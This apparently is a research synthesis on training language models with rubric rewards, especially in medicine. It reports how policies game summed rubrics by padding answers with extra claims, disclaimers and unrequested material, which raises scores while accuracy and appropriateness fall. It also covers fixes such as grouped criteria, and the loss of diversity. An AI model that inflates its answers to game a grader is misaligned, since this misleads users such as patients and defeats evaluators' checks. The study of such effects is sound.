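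In all four runs, judges without the rubric usually found the trained model more complete but worse on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. With a stronger training judge, the drop in overall quality shrank from 2.26 points to about 1 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the science run with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric. Limited computing power allowed only one run per setting, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

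The losses were smaller on HealthBench prompts, and length is a more likely reason than HealthBench's rubrics. The trained model's answers were 2.8 times as long as the base model's on the original prompts and 1.7 times as long on HealthBench prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller losses fit with HealthBench's rubrics, which put more weight on avoiding faults. But the rubrics can't have softened the losses, because the policy never trained on them and the judges who gave these ratings never saw them.

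This run's score on HealthBench's own rubrics rose substantially, from 0.21 to about 0.31, but the judges without a rubric rated its answers slightly worse overall than before. So although HealthBench is a good independent check for judge error, it can miss some of the same qualities as the training rubric.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable judges, concludes from these results that a better judge does not fix a misspecified rubric. This is a fair reading, but it is not independent evidence because it relies on the same experiment.

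### A warning sign that depends on the rubric

Running three frontier models as judges on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a warning sign that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how much the policy's writing changes when it can see the rubric.

They put the rubric into the policy's own instructions and sampled 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. For each answer, they then calculated the average log-probability per token under the policy, with the rubric in view and without it:

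gap = average of (log-probability without rubric − log-probability with rubric)

Suppose the log-probability of an answer is −0.9 per token without the rubric and −0.6 with it, a gap of −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it would write if it could see the rubric.

The gap tracked the panel's rubric reward, with a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 within each of the four main runs. With weak judges, the gap stalled or reversed in the middle of training, at roughly the point where the panel's reward peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop. In the three medical runs with the weak judge, at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, stopping where the gap was closest to zero would have given up at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the weak judge's reward peaked.

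However, the panel's reward in these tests comes from the same rubric that the policy sees when the gap is measured. A close match between the reward and the gap therefore shows only that the gap indicates whether the policy is really learning to satisfy the rubric. Answers written with the rubric in view might also be better in ways it doesn't list, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the gap against judgments made without a rubric.

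The medical run with the strong judge gives a reason to doubt that a closing gap means training is going well. The gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, yet the panel without the rubric preferred the base model to that checkpoint on 78.4% of prompts.

### How an answer gains points by adding claims

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the losses come from what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check for each one. Criteria that reward including something carry 90.2% of the weight, those that reward avoiding something carry 8.6%, and those that fit neither group carry 1.1%.

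Almost half of the total rubric weight goes to criteria that look for specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Another 8.4% goes to safety disclaimers, and only 3.6% goes to criteria that require the judge to check whether the answer is correct.

In the medical run with the strong judge, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change adds about 13.4 points to a rubric score out of 100, and the second subtracts about 0.2. Disclaimers gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because the same sentence about consulting a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

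Satisfying more inclusion criteria can lead a policy to make false statements, even though most of the criteria require something true. This could be because the policy writes its answers without access to the rubric. When the team gave the base model the rubric, its answers scored 0.75 with the panel, compared with 0.25 when it answered normally. The base model could therefore already write most of the listed content when given the rubric. Without it, a policy can raise its score by making many plausible claims, some of which will match a criterion.

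Answer A in the bicarbonate example earned 3.4 of 5.3 points, or 0.64. Suppose the policy adds ten sentences about treating acidic blood. One happens to warn against correcting too fast, which earns 0.9 points, and another interprets the base deficit, which earns 0.3. The other eight match no criterion, and two are false. The score rises to 4.6 of 5.3 points, or 0.87. GRPO then reinforces the whole answer, including the false sentences.

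Adding a criterion against errors may not change this. Suppose the rubric also gives 0.2 points for an answer with no incorrect statements, which is 3.6% of the new total of 5.5. If answer A has no errors, it scores 3.6 / 5.5 = 0.65. The longer answer loses the 0.2 points but still scores 4.6 / 5.5 = 0.84. Since the judge can only mark this criterion as met or unmet, a second or third false statement does not lower the score further.

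Rubric writers also can't easily list errors in advance. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took answers to medical questions from three benchmarks and inserted one clinical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a wrong blood-pressure target. They scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric, and the most common result was a tie. HealthBench's rubrics did best, but they ranked the original answer above the altered one only 59.9% of the time, counting a tie as half a success, compared with 50% for guessing.

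Doctors and other clinical reviewers examined a sample of the errors, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed unanimously that wrong doses and thresholds could do so, yet the rubrics were among the worst at detecting these errors. An answer may contain dozens of numbers, and a rubric writer can't predict which one will be wrong.

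A rubric is much better at catching an error when a criterion names the fact that the error changes. A false statement will therefore often lower the score if it replaces a listed fact, but often won't if it is added alongside the listed facts. Farrow and colleagues inserted the errors on purpose and trained no models, so their study shows that such gaps exist but not that training exploits them.

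Measurements taken during training are consistent with this explanation. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. The more inclusion criteria an answer satisfied, the longer it tended to be (a correlation of 0.53), the more claims it made (0.44) and the more incorrect claims it made (0.20). Avoidance criteria had no such relationship with length or the number of claims.

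Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt with itself because difficult prompts lead to both low rubric scores and many errors, which would hide the pattern. This removes the effect of difficulty but not of time. Rubric scores, length and errors all rose during training, and quantities that rise together correlate even if none causes another. The researchers therefore call this evidence correlational and suggest testing the cause by changing the weights of the criteria or adding criteria against specific faults.

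### Changing only the reward

A different experiment comes closer to such a test. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on the same 4,000 prompts and changed only the reward. One reward measured how many points in a prompt-specific rubric the answer covered, and every criterion gave credit for including something. Another reward did not depend on coverage and gave credit only if a judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer. The team repeated the experiment with a second model. The table shows results averaged over four tests of factual writing.

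| Model and reward | Rubric coverage | Factual claims per answer | Answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.459 | 16.0 | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, rubric only | 0.546 | 36.0 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, support only | 0.334 | 11.7 | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 0.364 | 19.4 | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rubric only | 0.528 | 34.5 | 14.9% |
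| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, support only | 0.163 | 8.6 | 51.2% |

In both models, the rubric reward led to answers with more claims, and fewer answers were fully supported. With the support reward, the models learned to make fewer claims, and more answers were fully supported. Because only the reward differed, these results show much more directly than correlations that rewarding coverage alone can reduce accuracy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also predicts this result when two qualities compete.

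Training on the rubric reward did improve results on creative-writing prompts, where a judge comparing whole answers preferred Qwen3-4B's answer to a fixed competitor's 37.6% of the time, up from 20.8% before training. Fiction contains fewer facts to get wrong, and a judge may also favor the extra detail.

### More errors or less reliable claims

An answer can contain more errors because it makes more claims or because each claim is less reliable. The table's support measure can't separate these two causes, because a single unsupported sentence fails the whole answer, so longer answers have more chances to fail.

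A rough calculation suggests that length explains the drop in fully supported answers for Qwen3-4B. It assumes that each claim has the same independent chance of being supported. Before training, 21.4% of answers were fully supported at 16 claims each, which implies a chance of about 91% per claim. At that rate, only about 3% of answers with 36 claims would be fully supported. The actual figure after training was 9.7%, which implies about 94% per claim. Errors cluster in practice and the four tests differ, so the small improvement may mean nothing, but these figures give no sign that individual claims became less reliable.

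Mahmoud and colleagues found similar results. Satisfying more inclusion criteria was correlated with making more incorrect claims, but not with a higher share of incorrect claims (correlation −0.008). Their ratings of factual correctness also depend on the number of errors, since judges were told to give a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four. The drop in ratings from 4.85 to 4.00 could therefore come from longer answers alone.

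Longer responses may also be somewhat less reliable. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of a model's claims were correct when it wrote biographies of about 100 words, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 100-word biography with 10 claims contains about half an error on average, and a 500-word biography with 50 claims nearly five. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of claims, and the rest from lower reliability.

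The distinction may not matter much to a patient, since one wrong dose can do harm whether it appears among ten correct statements or thirty. But it matters for describing what training did, because a model that produces more statements at the same level of reliability hasn't lost any knowledge.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments trained small models. The best evidence from a large one is *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical model with 235 billion parameters. Its developers, who had trained the previous version mainly on rubrics, found that once a model meets the common criteria, it tends to add rarer clinical details to try to earn the remaining points, and this increases the risk of false statements.

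Researchers compared two versions of a model, one trained without a reward for factual accuracy and one whose claims were also checked against medical sources during training. The version without the checks scored slightly higher on HealthBench, 66.2 against 65.1. But an automated fact-checker with search access refuted 4.68% of its claims, compared with 2.45% for the other version. In a separate comparison of training methods, the run without fact checks reached the highest HealthBench score while its hallucination rate (the rate of false or unsupported claims) rose to about 8%.

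These are rates per claim, so longer answers can't explain the difference simply by containing more claims. At this scale, the claims seem to have become less reliable. However, the developers tested their own model, and their final test used a more careful version of the fact-checker that supplied the training reward. This probably favors the model trained with that fact-checker.

OpenAI described a related pattern in its o3 model in 2025. On questions about people, o3 made more claims than the earlier o1, including more correct ones and more hallucinated ones. OpenAI didn't connect this to rubrics. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) suggests that reasoning models may hallucinate more because their reinforcement learning mostly targets mathematics and code and often overlooks factual accuracy. If so, the problem could arise with any reward that doesn't check facts, whether or not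 it is itemized.

Neither the Baichuan nor the OpenAI results compare whole answers with and without a rubric. For large models, there is therefore evidence about accuracy but little about relevance or brevity. It is also unclear whether the losses come from criteria missing from the rubric or from how the reward adds up the criteria it has.

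## Missing criteria or the way criteria are added up

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the losses to criteria missing from the rubrics. A rival explanation is that the verdicts are added up to produce the reward, so points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another, even when the lost one matters most.

For the bicarbonate prompt, suppose answer E recommends 400 mEq instead of about 150 but meets the other six criteria. It earns 4.3 of the 5.3 points, or 0.81. Answer A recommends the right dose but omits the warning and two other items, and earns 0.64. GRPO would therefore favor the answer with the wrong dose, although the rubric lists the right dose as essential and every verdict is correct.

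*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this compensation between criteria is the main reason medical models get worse. The paper proposes another way of combining criteria, called ProRubric, and tests its explanation by keeping the criteria fixed while changing other parts of the training.

### More coverage, less appropriate answers

The ProRubric team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical prompts from RubricHub, which also supplied the rubrics for Mahmoud and colleagues. The standard version used a weighted sum as the reward. The team ran the main comparisons with three random seeds, so unlike the earlier experiments, these show how much results vary between runs. Doubao-mini supplied the rewards, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another company, did most of the evaluation.

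The evaluation used two scores from HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind of score that rubric training aims to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Agreement between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and physicians on these criteria is almost as high as agreement among physicians (0.62 versus 0.65 on a standard measure).

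Training the 4B model raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In the 8B model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

In one HealthBench example, the user writes only "My baby has a fever," and the trained 4B policy replies with 10,890 characters. Two physician criteria apply. The first requires the reply to convey suitable urgency without alarm and to include a referral that isn't lost in a long text. The second requires it either to ask for the facts needed to tell whether this is an emergency or to give advice for each likely situation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the long reply as meeting neither. The policy trained with ProRubric replied in 5,277 characters and met both.

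### Changing other parts of the training

The table shows the main medical results for the 4B model. Every policy except the one with a strong penalty writes several times as much as the base model.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
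| Sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Sum, one appropriateness criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, same criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

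Answer length may explain some of the drop in appropriateness, but not all of it. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so this test doesn't fully rule out an effect of length. But ProRubric's answers were even longer and scored almost 10 points higher.

The team also tried a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Weak penalties reduced coverage and left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9. A strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, which the team attributes to the policy having stopped learning. That explanation seems too dismissive, because coverage was still 1.8 points above the base model's and slightly higher than with the middle penalty (27.7). The strong penalty therefore greatly improved appropriateness with little loss of coverage.

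Appropriateness also dropped under other judges, though the size of the drop varied. GPT-5.6-luna gave the base model 33.7 for appropriateness and the policy trained on the sum 14.4, and it ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge, the drop was only 8.2 points. A developer who evaluates a model with a judge closely related to the one used in training could therefore miss most of the damage.

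The training data don't seem to be the cause either. Without using reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the base model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3. This model also matched ProRubric on HealthBench's ordinary score, 35.1 against 34.7, although its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points. The control changes more than the algorithm, because the model learns from ready-made answers instead of its own. Still, it shows that answers chosen for high rubric scores need not be inappropriate.

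The team tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to formatting criteria or duplicates, but appropriateness stayed at about 25. Extra weight increases the penalty for a missed decision, but a policy can still make up the lost points on other criteria.

### Groups that must hold together

ProRubric changes the unit that earns points. It sorts a rubric into two to five groups that correspond to stages of the task, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer meets criterion i, or avoids the fault that i describes, and 0 otherwise. Then

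group verdict sₖ = product of qᵢ over the criteria in group k

reward = Σ Wₖsₖ / Σ Wₖ

where Wₖ is the combined weight of the criteria in group k (equal weights for all groups would be another option).

Suppose the bicarbonate rubric has three groups. The dose group has a total weight of 3.4 and contains the formula, the recommended dose, the steps and the patient's values. The caution group has a weight of 1.6 and contains the explanation of the partial dose and the warning. The third group has a weight of 0.3 and contains only the base deficit.

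| Answer | Sum | Groups | Groups with a failure clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right dose, no warning | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| B: right dose, nearly complete | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| C: B plus a made-up paragraph | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| E: wrong dose, everything else | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Grouping moves E below A, because a wrong dose now loses all the points in the dose group. E still gets some reward, since the reward adds up the groups. Grouping doesn't penalize C's extra paragraph, which breaks no criterion.

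For such cases, ProRubric adds a failure clause to each group. This is a sentence naming something that makes the group fail, whatever else the answer contains. In the last column, the caution group fails if the answer gives made-up advice about other drugs. In a real example about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. The group on possible causes fails if the answer mentions only harmless causes.

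Grouping criteria also changes how much a policy gains from meeting any one of them. When the criteria are summed, the warning about correcting too fast always adds 0.9 / 5.3 = 0.17. In the caution group, its value depends on how often the policy also explains the partial dose. If the policy does so 20% of the time, independently of the warning, the warning adds 0.2 × 1.6 / 5.3 = 0.06 on average. At 90%, it adds 0.27. The reward thus favors finishing a nearly complete group over meeting easy criteria across many groups.

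Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the 28.1 points lost. Having the judge give one overall rating for the same list, as Gunjal and colleagues had tried, worked about as well as ProRubric. The pattern was the same for the 8B model.

Strict all-or-nothing verdicts made little difference. A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and a version with only one group reached 36.9. The team therefore doesn't claim that the all-or-nothing rule is best. In all the better versions, the judge never scores a single criterion by itself.

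These versions change the judge's task as well as the arithmetic, which complicates the argument. A judge giving an overall score can mark down a rambling answer even if no criterion mentions rambling, and so can supply some of the missing criteria itself. A judge giving one verdict on whether a whole group of criteria is met, as in these runs, may do the same to a lesser degree. A cleaner experiment would collect the usual separate verdicts and multiply them afterward.

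### Reading the incentives before training

ProRubric also tests what the rewards favor without training a model. It makes small edits to the base model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measures how the reward changes on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unneeded high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
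| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase shows how much the reward changes when the meaning stays the same. When the criteria are summed, merely naming an item raises the reward by far more than that, while deleting the most important advice lowers it by less than a point. A policy could therefore get a higher reward by dropping the advice and naming one item. Grouping the criteria removes the reward for merely naming an item.

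But deleting the key recommendation still lowers the score only a little when criteria are grouped. If compensation for a missed decision were the main problem, grouping should make that drop large. Perhaps the base model's answers already fail most groups, so a deletion can't lower the score much further. The result for the unneeded test is more clearly a problem of missing criteria. The test barely lowers the summed score because no criterion forbids it, and the largest penalty comes from ProRubric, which has failure clauses.

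### Both explanations hold in part

Failure clauses add requirements that the original rubric lacked, so ProRubric's results don't come only from how it adds up the criteria. The clauses seem to contribute little, though. Without most of them, the appropriateness score was 34.5 instead of 36.8, a difference smaller than the spread between ProRubric's runs.

A further experiment tests the missing-criteria account better. The team added one criterion to every rubric, rewarding answers that address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary sum, this addition raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as regrouping the whole list did, and coverage didn't fall. The team doesn't count the criterion as part of its method because it covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason not to highlight the gain, but the gain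 is still evidence about the cause, from the kind of test that Mahmoud and colleagues had proposed.

The two changes also work together. ProRubric with the added criterion reached 43.1, and one overall score with the same criterion reached 44.1. Changing either the sum or the criteria reduces the damage, most plausibly because the sum rewards the policy for continuing to add material and the missing criteria leave the additions unpenalized.

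Neither change eliminates the drop in appropriateness. With ProRubric alone, appropriateness ends 17 points below the base model, and with the best combination it ends 10 points below. In a repeat of the medical runs with regular checks, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps when the criteria were summed. With ProRubric it was still 50.3 at step 50, but it ended at 35.3. A model trained with ProRubric can still collect points across groups, and its answers grew to more than three times as long as the base model's. The team argues that the base model's high appropriateness partly reflects conservative answers that leave many requirements unmet, but those answers do score better on the physicians' criteria.

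### Other tests of the sum

A larger medical model gives similar results. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, compares two rewards built from the same rubrics. One added up separate verdicts on the criteria, and the other was a single score from a judge that read the whole rubric. After 200 training steps, the model trained on the sum scored 56.19 on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the benchmark, and the model trained on the single score scored 50.50. After an adjustment for length, the sum-trained model scored only 3.82, compared with 31.94 for the other. Its answers were about twice as long and met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9%.

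NAVER suggests that an overall score stops rising once further details no longer impress the judge, while a summed score rises with each additional rubric item the response meets. The company chose the overall score for its model. Most of its comparisons use one run each. This comparison also has the same ambiguity as the ProRubric test, because a judge giving an overall score can apply standards that the rubric doesn't list.

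Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, avoid that ambiguity by keeping the separate scores and changing only the calculation. Their method, GEAR, starts from the observation that some criteria make sense only if others hold. Credit for using evidence, for example, should shrink if the facts are wrong. GEAR multiplies the score of a dependent criterion by

p + (1 − p)λ

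where p is the estimated probability that the answer meets the prerequisite and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. For a strong prerequisite, λ is 0.2. If the judge gives the use of evidence 0.9 but the facts only 0.1, the credit drops from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.25.

GEAR averaged 73.3 across two models and three benchmarks, and the plain sum averaged 66.5. Writing the same dependencies into the text of the criteria and then using a plain sum gave 70.2, about half of the improvement, so better wording and a better way of adding up the criteria each helped here too. But these benchmarks score answers with rubrics, so the gains are weak evidence about unmeasured qualities, and Lv and colleagues note that GEAR can't recover a criterion that the rubric omits.

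Stricter rules can also make models worse. When Lv and colleagues removed all credit for a criterion whose prerequisite failed, both models did worse than with the plain sum, probably because one wrong verdict can erase credit that an answer deserves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, nevertheless use a strict rule to train a model on questions about images. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward, even if it meets all the non-essential ones. They check as many criteria as they can with ordinary programs, so wrong verdicts are less of a concern than with a judge alone.

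Summing the criteria also has advantages. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that partial credit lets training distinguish a poor answer from a half-good one, and that independent judge errors tend to average out over many criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that a single verdict on a whole rubric weakens the signal about each criterion. ProRubric's one-group version loses partial credit, and as a result every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of its GRPO groups, so the policy had nothing to learn from those groups.

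### Subjects where trained models do better

The ProRubric team trained separate policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. Two judges who saw no rubric then compared the base model with each policy trained on the sum. The table shows how often they preferred the base model, excluding ties and comparisons where the verdict changed with the order of the answers. The last column shows the change in a second measure of appropriateness, which uses the same four general criteria in every subject: answering the main request first, fitting the user's situation, avoiding needless material and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

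| Subject | Base preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Base preferred by GPT-5.6-luna | Change in general appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1% | 90% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0% | 1% | +16.0 |

The judges almost always preferred the trained model's writing. They also preferred its dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. Training on a summed rubric therefore doesn't make answers worse overall in every subject.

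The disagreement in science seems to be about what makes a good answer. The trained model's answers covered more but almost never passed the criterion against needless material, while the base model's passed it 35–42% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave the extra coverage more weight than the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Readers could disagree in the same way, since a researcher surveying a field may want the longer answer and a student with one question may not.

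How much aggregation matters also varies by domain. In dialogue, regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered the entire loss in the one run that the team reports. In science, regrouping or using an overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The team concludes that the wording of the criteria also matters in science.

Differences in the rubrics explain some of this pattern. Naming an item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and a negligible amount in writing and science. Science criteria often ask for a derivation, which a policy can't fake by mentioning a term. But adding relevant, unrequested material raised the reward in every subject, including by 22.7 points in medicine and 18.9 in writing. Medicine and writing thus had similar incentives, although one had the largest loss and the other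 had the only gain.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that an answer meeting more criteria should rank higher. Their method for combining scores limits how much any one criterion can separate two answers, and it did best on a writing benchmark among the methods they compared. The assumption may be reasonable for a story or an essay, where more detail often improves the result. It is much less reasonable when a parent needs to know whether to call a doctor. The ProRubric team can't say whether the task or the rubric makes the difference, because science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question and those in the other subjects averaged 27 to 32. The team also leaves open why writing improved.

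## Loss of diversity, which no score for a single answer can show

In the ProRubric experiments, judges almost always preferred the writing of the model trained on a summed rubric. Unlike accuracy, though, diversity can only be judged across several answers. Each comparison used one answer from each model, so the judges couldn't have noticed if the trained model had begun to write much the same thing every time.

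The LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity* gives the example of the model Qwen3, which picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when a user asks for a random weekday. Any single "Wednesday" is a valid answer, so the fault shows up only over many answers.

Training maximizes the average reward per answer. When asked to name a weekday, a policy that always says Wednesday therefore gets the same average reward as one that names every weekday equally often. Adding criteria doesn't help, because the total is still a score for a single answer. Even a policy rewarded for originality could repeat one unusual answer. Designers can fix a rubric that neglects accuracy by adding a criterion for it, but to reward diversity they have to score several answers together.

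Whether users want variety depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) names creative writing and brainstorming as tasks where they usually do. But a patient who asks twice about a dose wants the same answer both times.

### How a small difference in score removes an answer

If training only maximized the average reward, the best policy would give the highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. When several answers tie for the highest score, any mixture of them earns the same average reward, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes for rewards that check only correctness. In practice, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies often undergo mode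 collapse, which means they settle on a few answers even though others earn as much or nearly as much.

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty for moving away from the base model. If that penalty has weight β, the best policy has an exact formula, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y under the base model, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers a and b, Z cancels:

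odds of a to b = base odds × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose the prompt asks for a metaphor about time, and the base model compares time to a river in half of its answers and to a thief in the other half. A judge scores clarity, imagery and fit, and gives the river 0.9 on all three and the thief 0.8. The last column of the table shows the effective number of answers (the exponential of the entropy), which is 2 when two answers are equally common and 1 when only one remains.

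| Policy | Odds, river to thief | Share of thief | Average on every attribute | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 : 1 | 50% | 0.850 | 2.00 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.7 : 1 | 27% | 0.873 | 1.79 |
| β = 0.02 | 148 : 1 | 0.7% | 0.899 | 1.04 |

With the weaker penalty, the average for each of the three attributes rises by about 0.05, and the thief almost disappears. A developer who looks only at the averages would see modest progress.

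Such a weak penalty is realistic. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image models with rubric-based rewards, uses values of 0.01 and 0.02. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents the formula as a guarantee against mode collapse. Every answer the base model could give does keep some probability, but a probability of 0.7% is a weak guarantee.

GRPO can also magnify small differences in score, because it divides them by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If half of a group's answers use the river and half use the thief, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 0.1 or by 0.01.

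A reward with several components, which some developers hope will prevent collapse, helps keep a training run from stalling. But the algorithm still adds up the components for each answer, so the reward still favors whichever answer has the highest total. *What Broke & Why* reports that a reward with several components survived where a single component collapsed, provided that the components were uncorrelated. When one component reaches its maximum, the policy can still learn from the others.

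### A preference for familiar text

Since tiny differences in reward can decide which answers survive, their source matters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters favor familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = true quality + α log π₀(y)

with the base model's probability standing in for familiarity. If α is positive, the best policy under a KL penalty raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. For example, if two answers are equally good and one is three times as likely in the base model, an exponent of 2 makes it nine times as likely. The bias thus works as a tiebreaker in favor of whatever was already common.

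To estimate α, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, the dataset of attribute ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An attribute head trained on these helpfulness ratings would probably learn the same preference.

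The estimate is less conclusive than it looks, because two equally correct answers can still differ in coherence, and the more probable one may be better written. Zhang and colleagues also fitted α to the log-probability per token, whereas their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. With β at 0.05, the exponent is then about 1.1 instead of 12.4. Even with this smaller exponent, if one 100-token answer has a log-probability 0.2 higher per token than another, its odds over the other grow by a further factor of about 10.

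The bias isn't necessary for collapse, either. In the river example, the two answers were equally familiar to the base model.

### Measuring variety

The oldest common measure of diversity counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of n words, across a set of answers. Because it measures wording, the count can be higher for a set with fewer ideas. The metaphors "Time is a river", "The hours flow like water" and "Days drift downstream" contain twelve words, all different, but express only one idea. "Time is a river", "Time is a thief" and "Time is a loom" also contain twelve words, only six of them distinct, but express three ideas.

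Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the measure is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings this way for more than 70 models, with 100 open-ended prompts and 50 answers per prompt from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8, while answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the identical motto for a social media page about success.

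However, answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so some similarity is inevitable. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They took answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected and paired those that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models therefore repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

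A third approach is to count ideas directly, by having a person or a model label the main idea of each answer. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. Some models listed several metaphors in one answer, so the measured diversity depends on how those lists are counted. The effective number of comparisons is 6.23 if every listed metaphor counts, and 1.86 among answers that committed to one metaphor.

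Nobody knows how varied people's answers to these prompts would be. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might repeat it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Artificial Hivemind* also doesn't compare models before and after training, so its similarity figures can't show that training caused the sameness.

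### Before and after training

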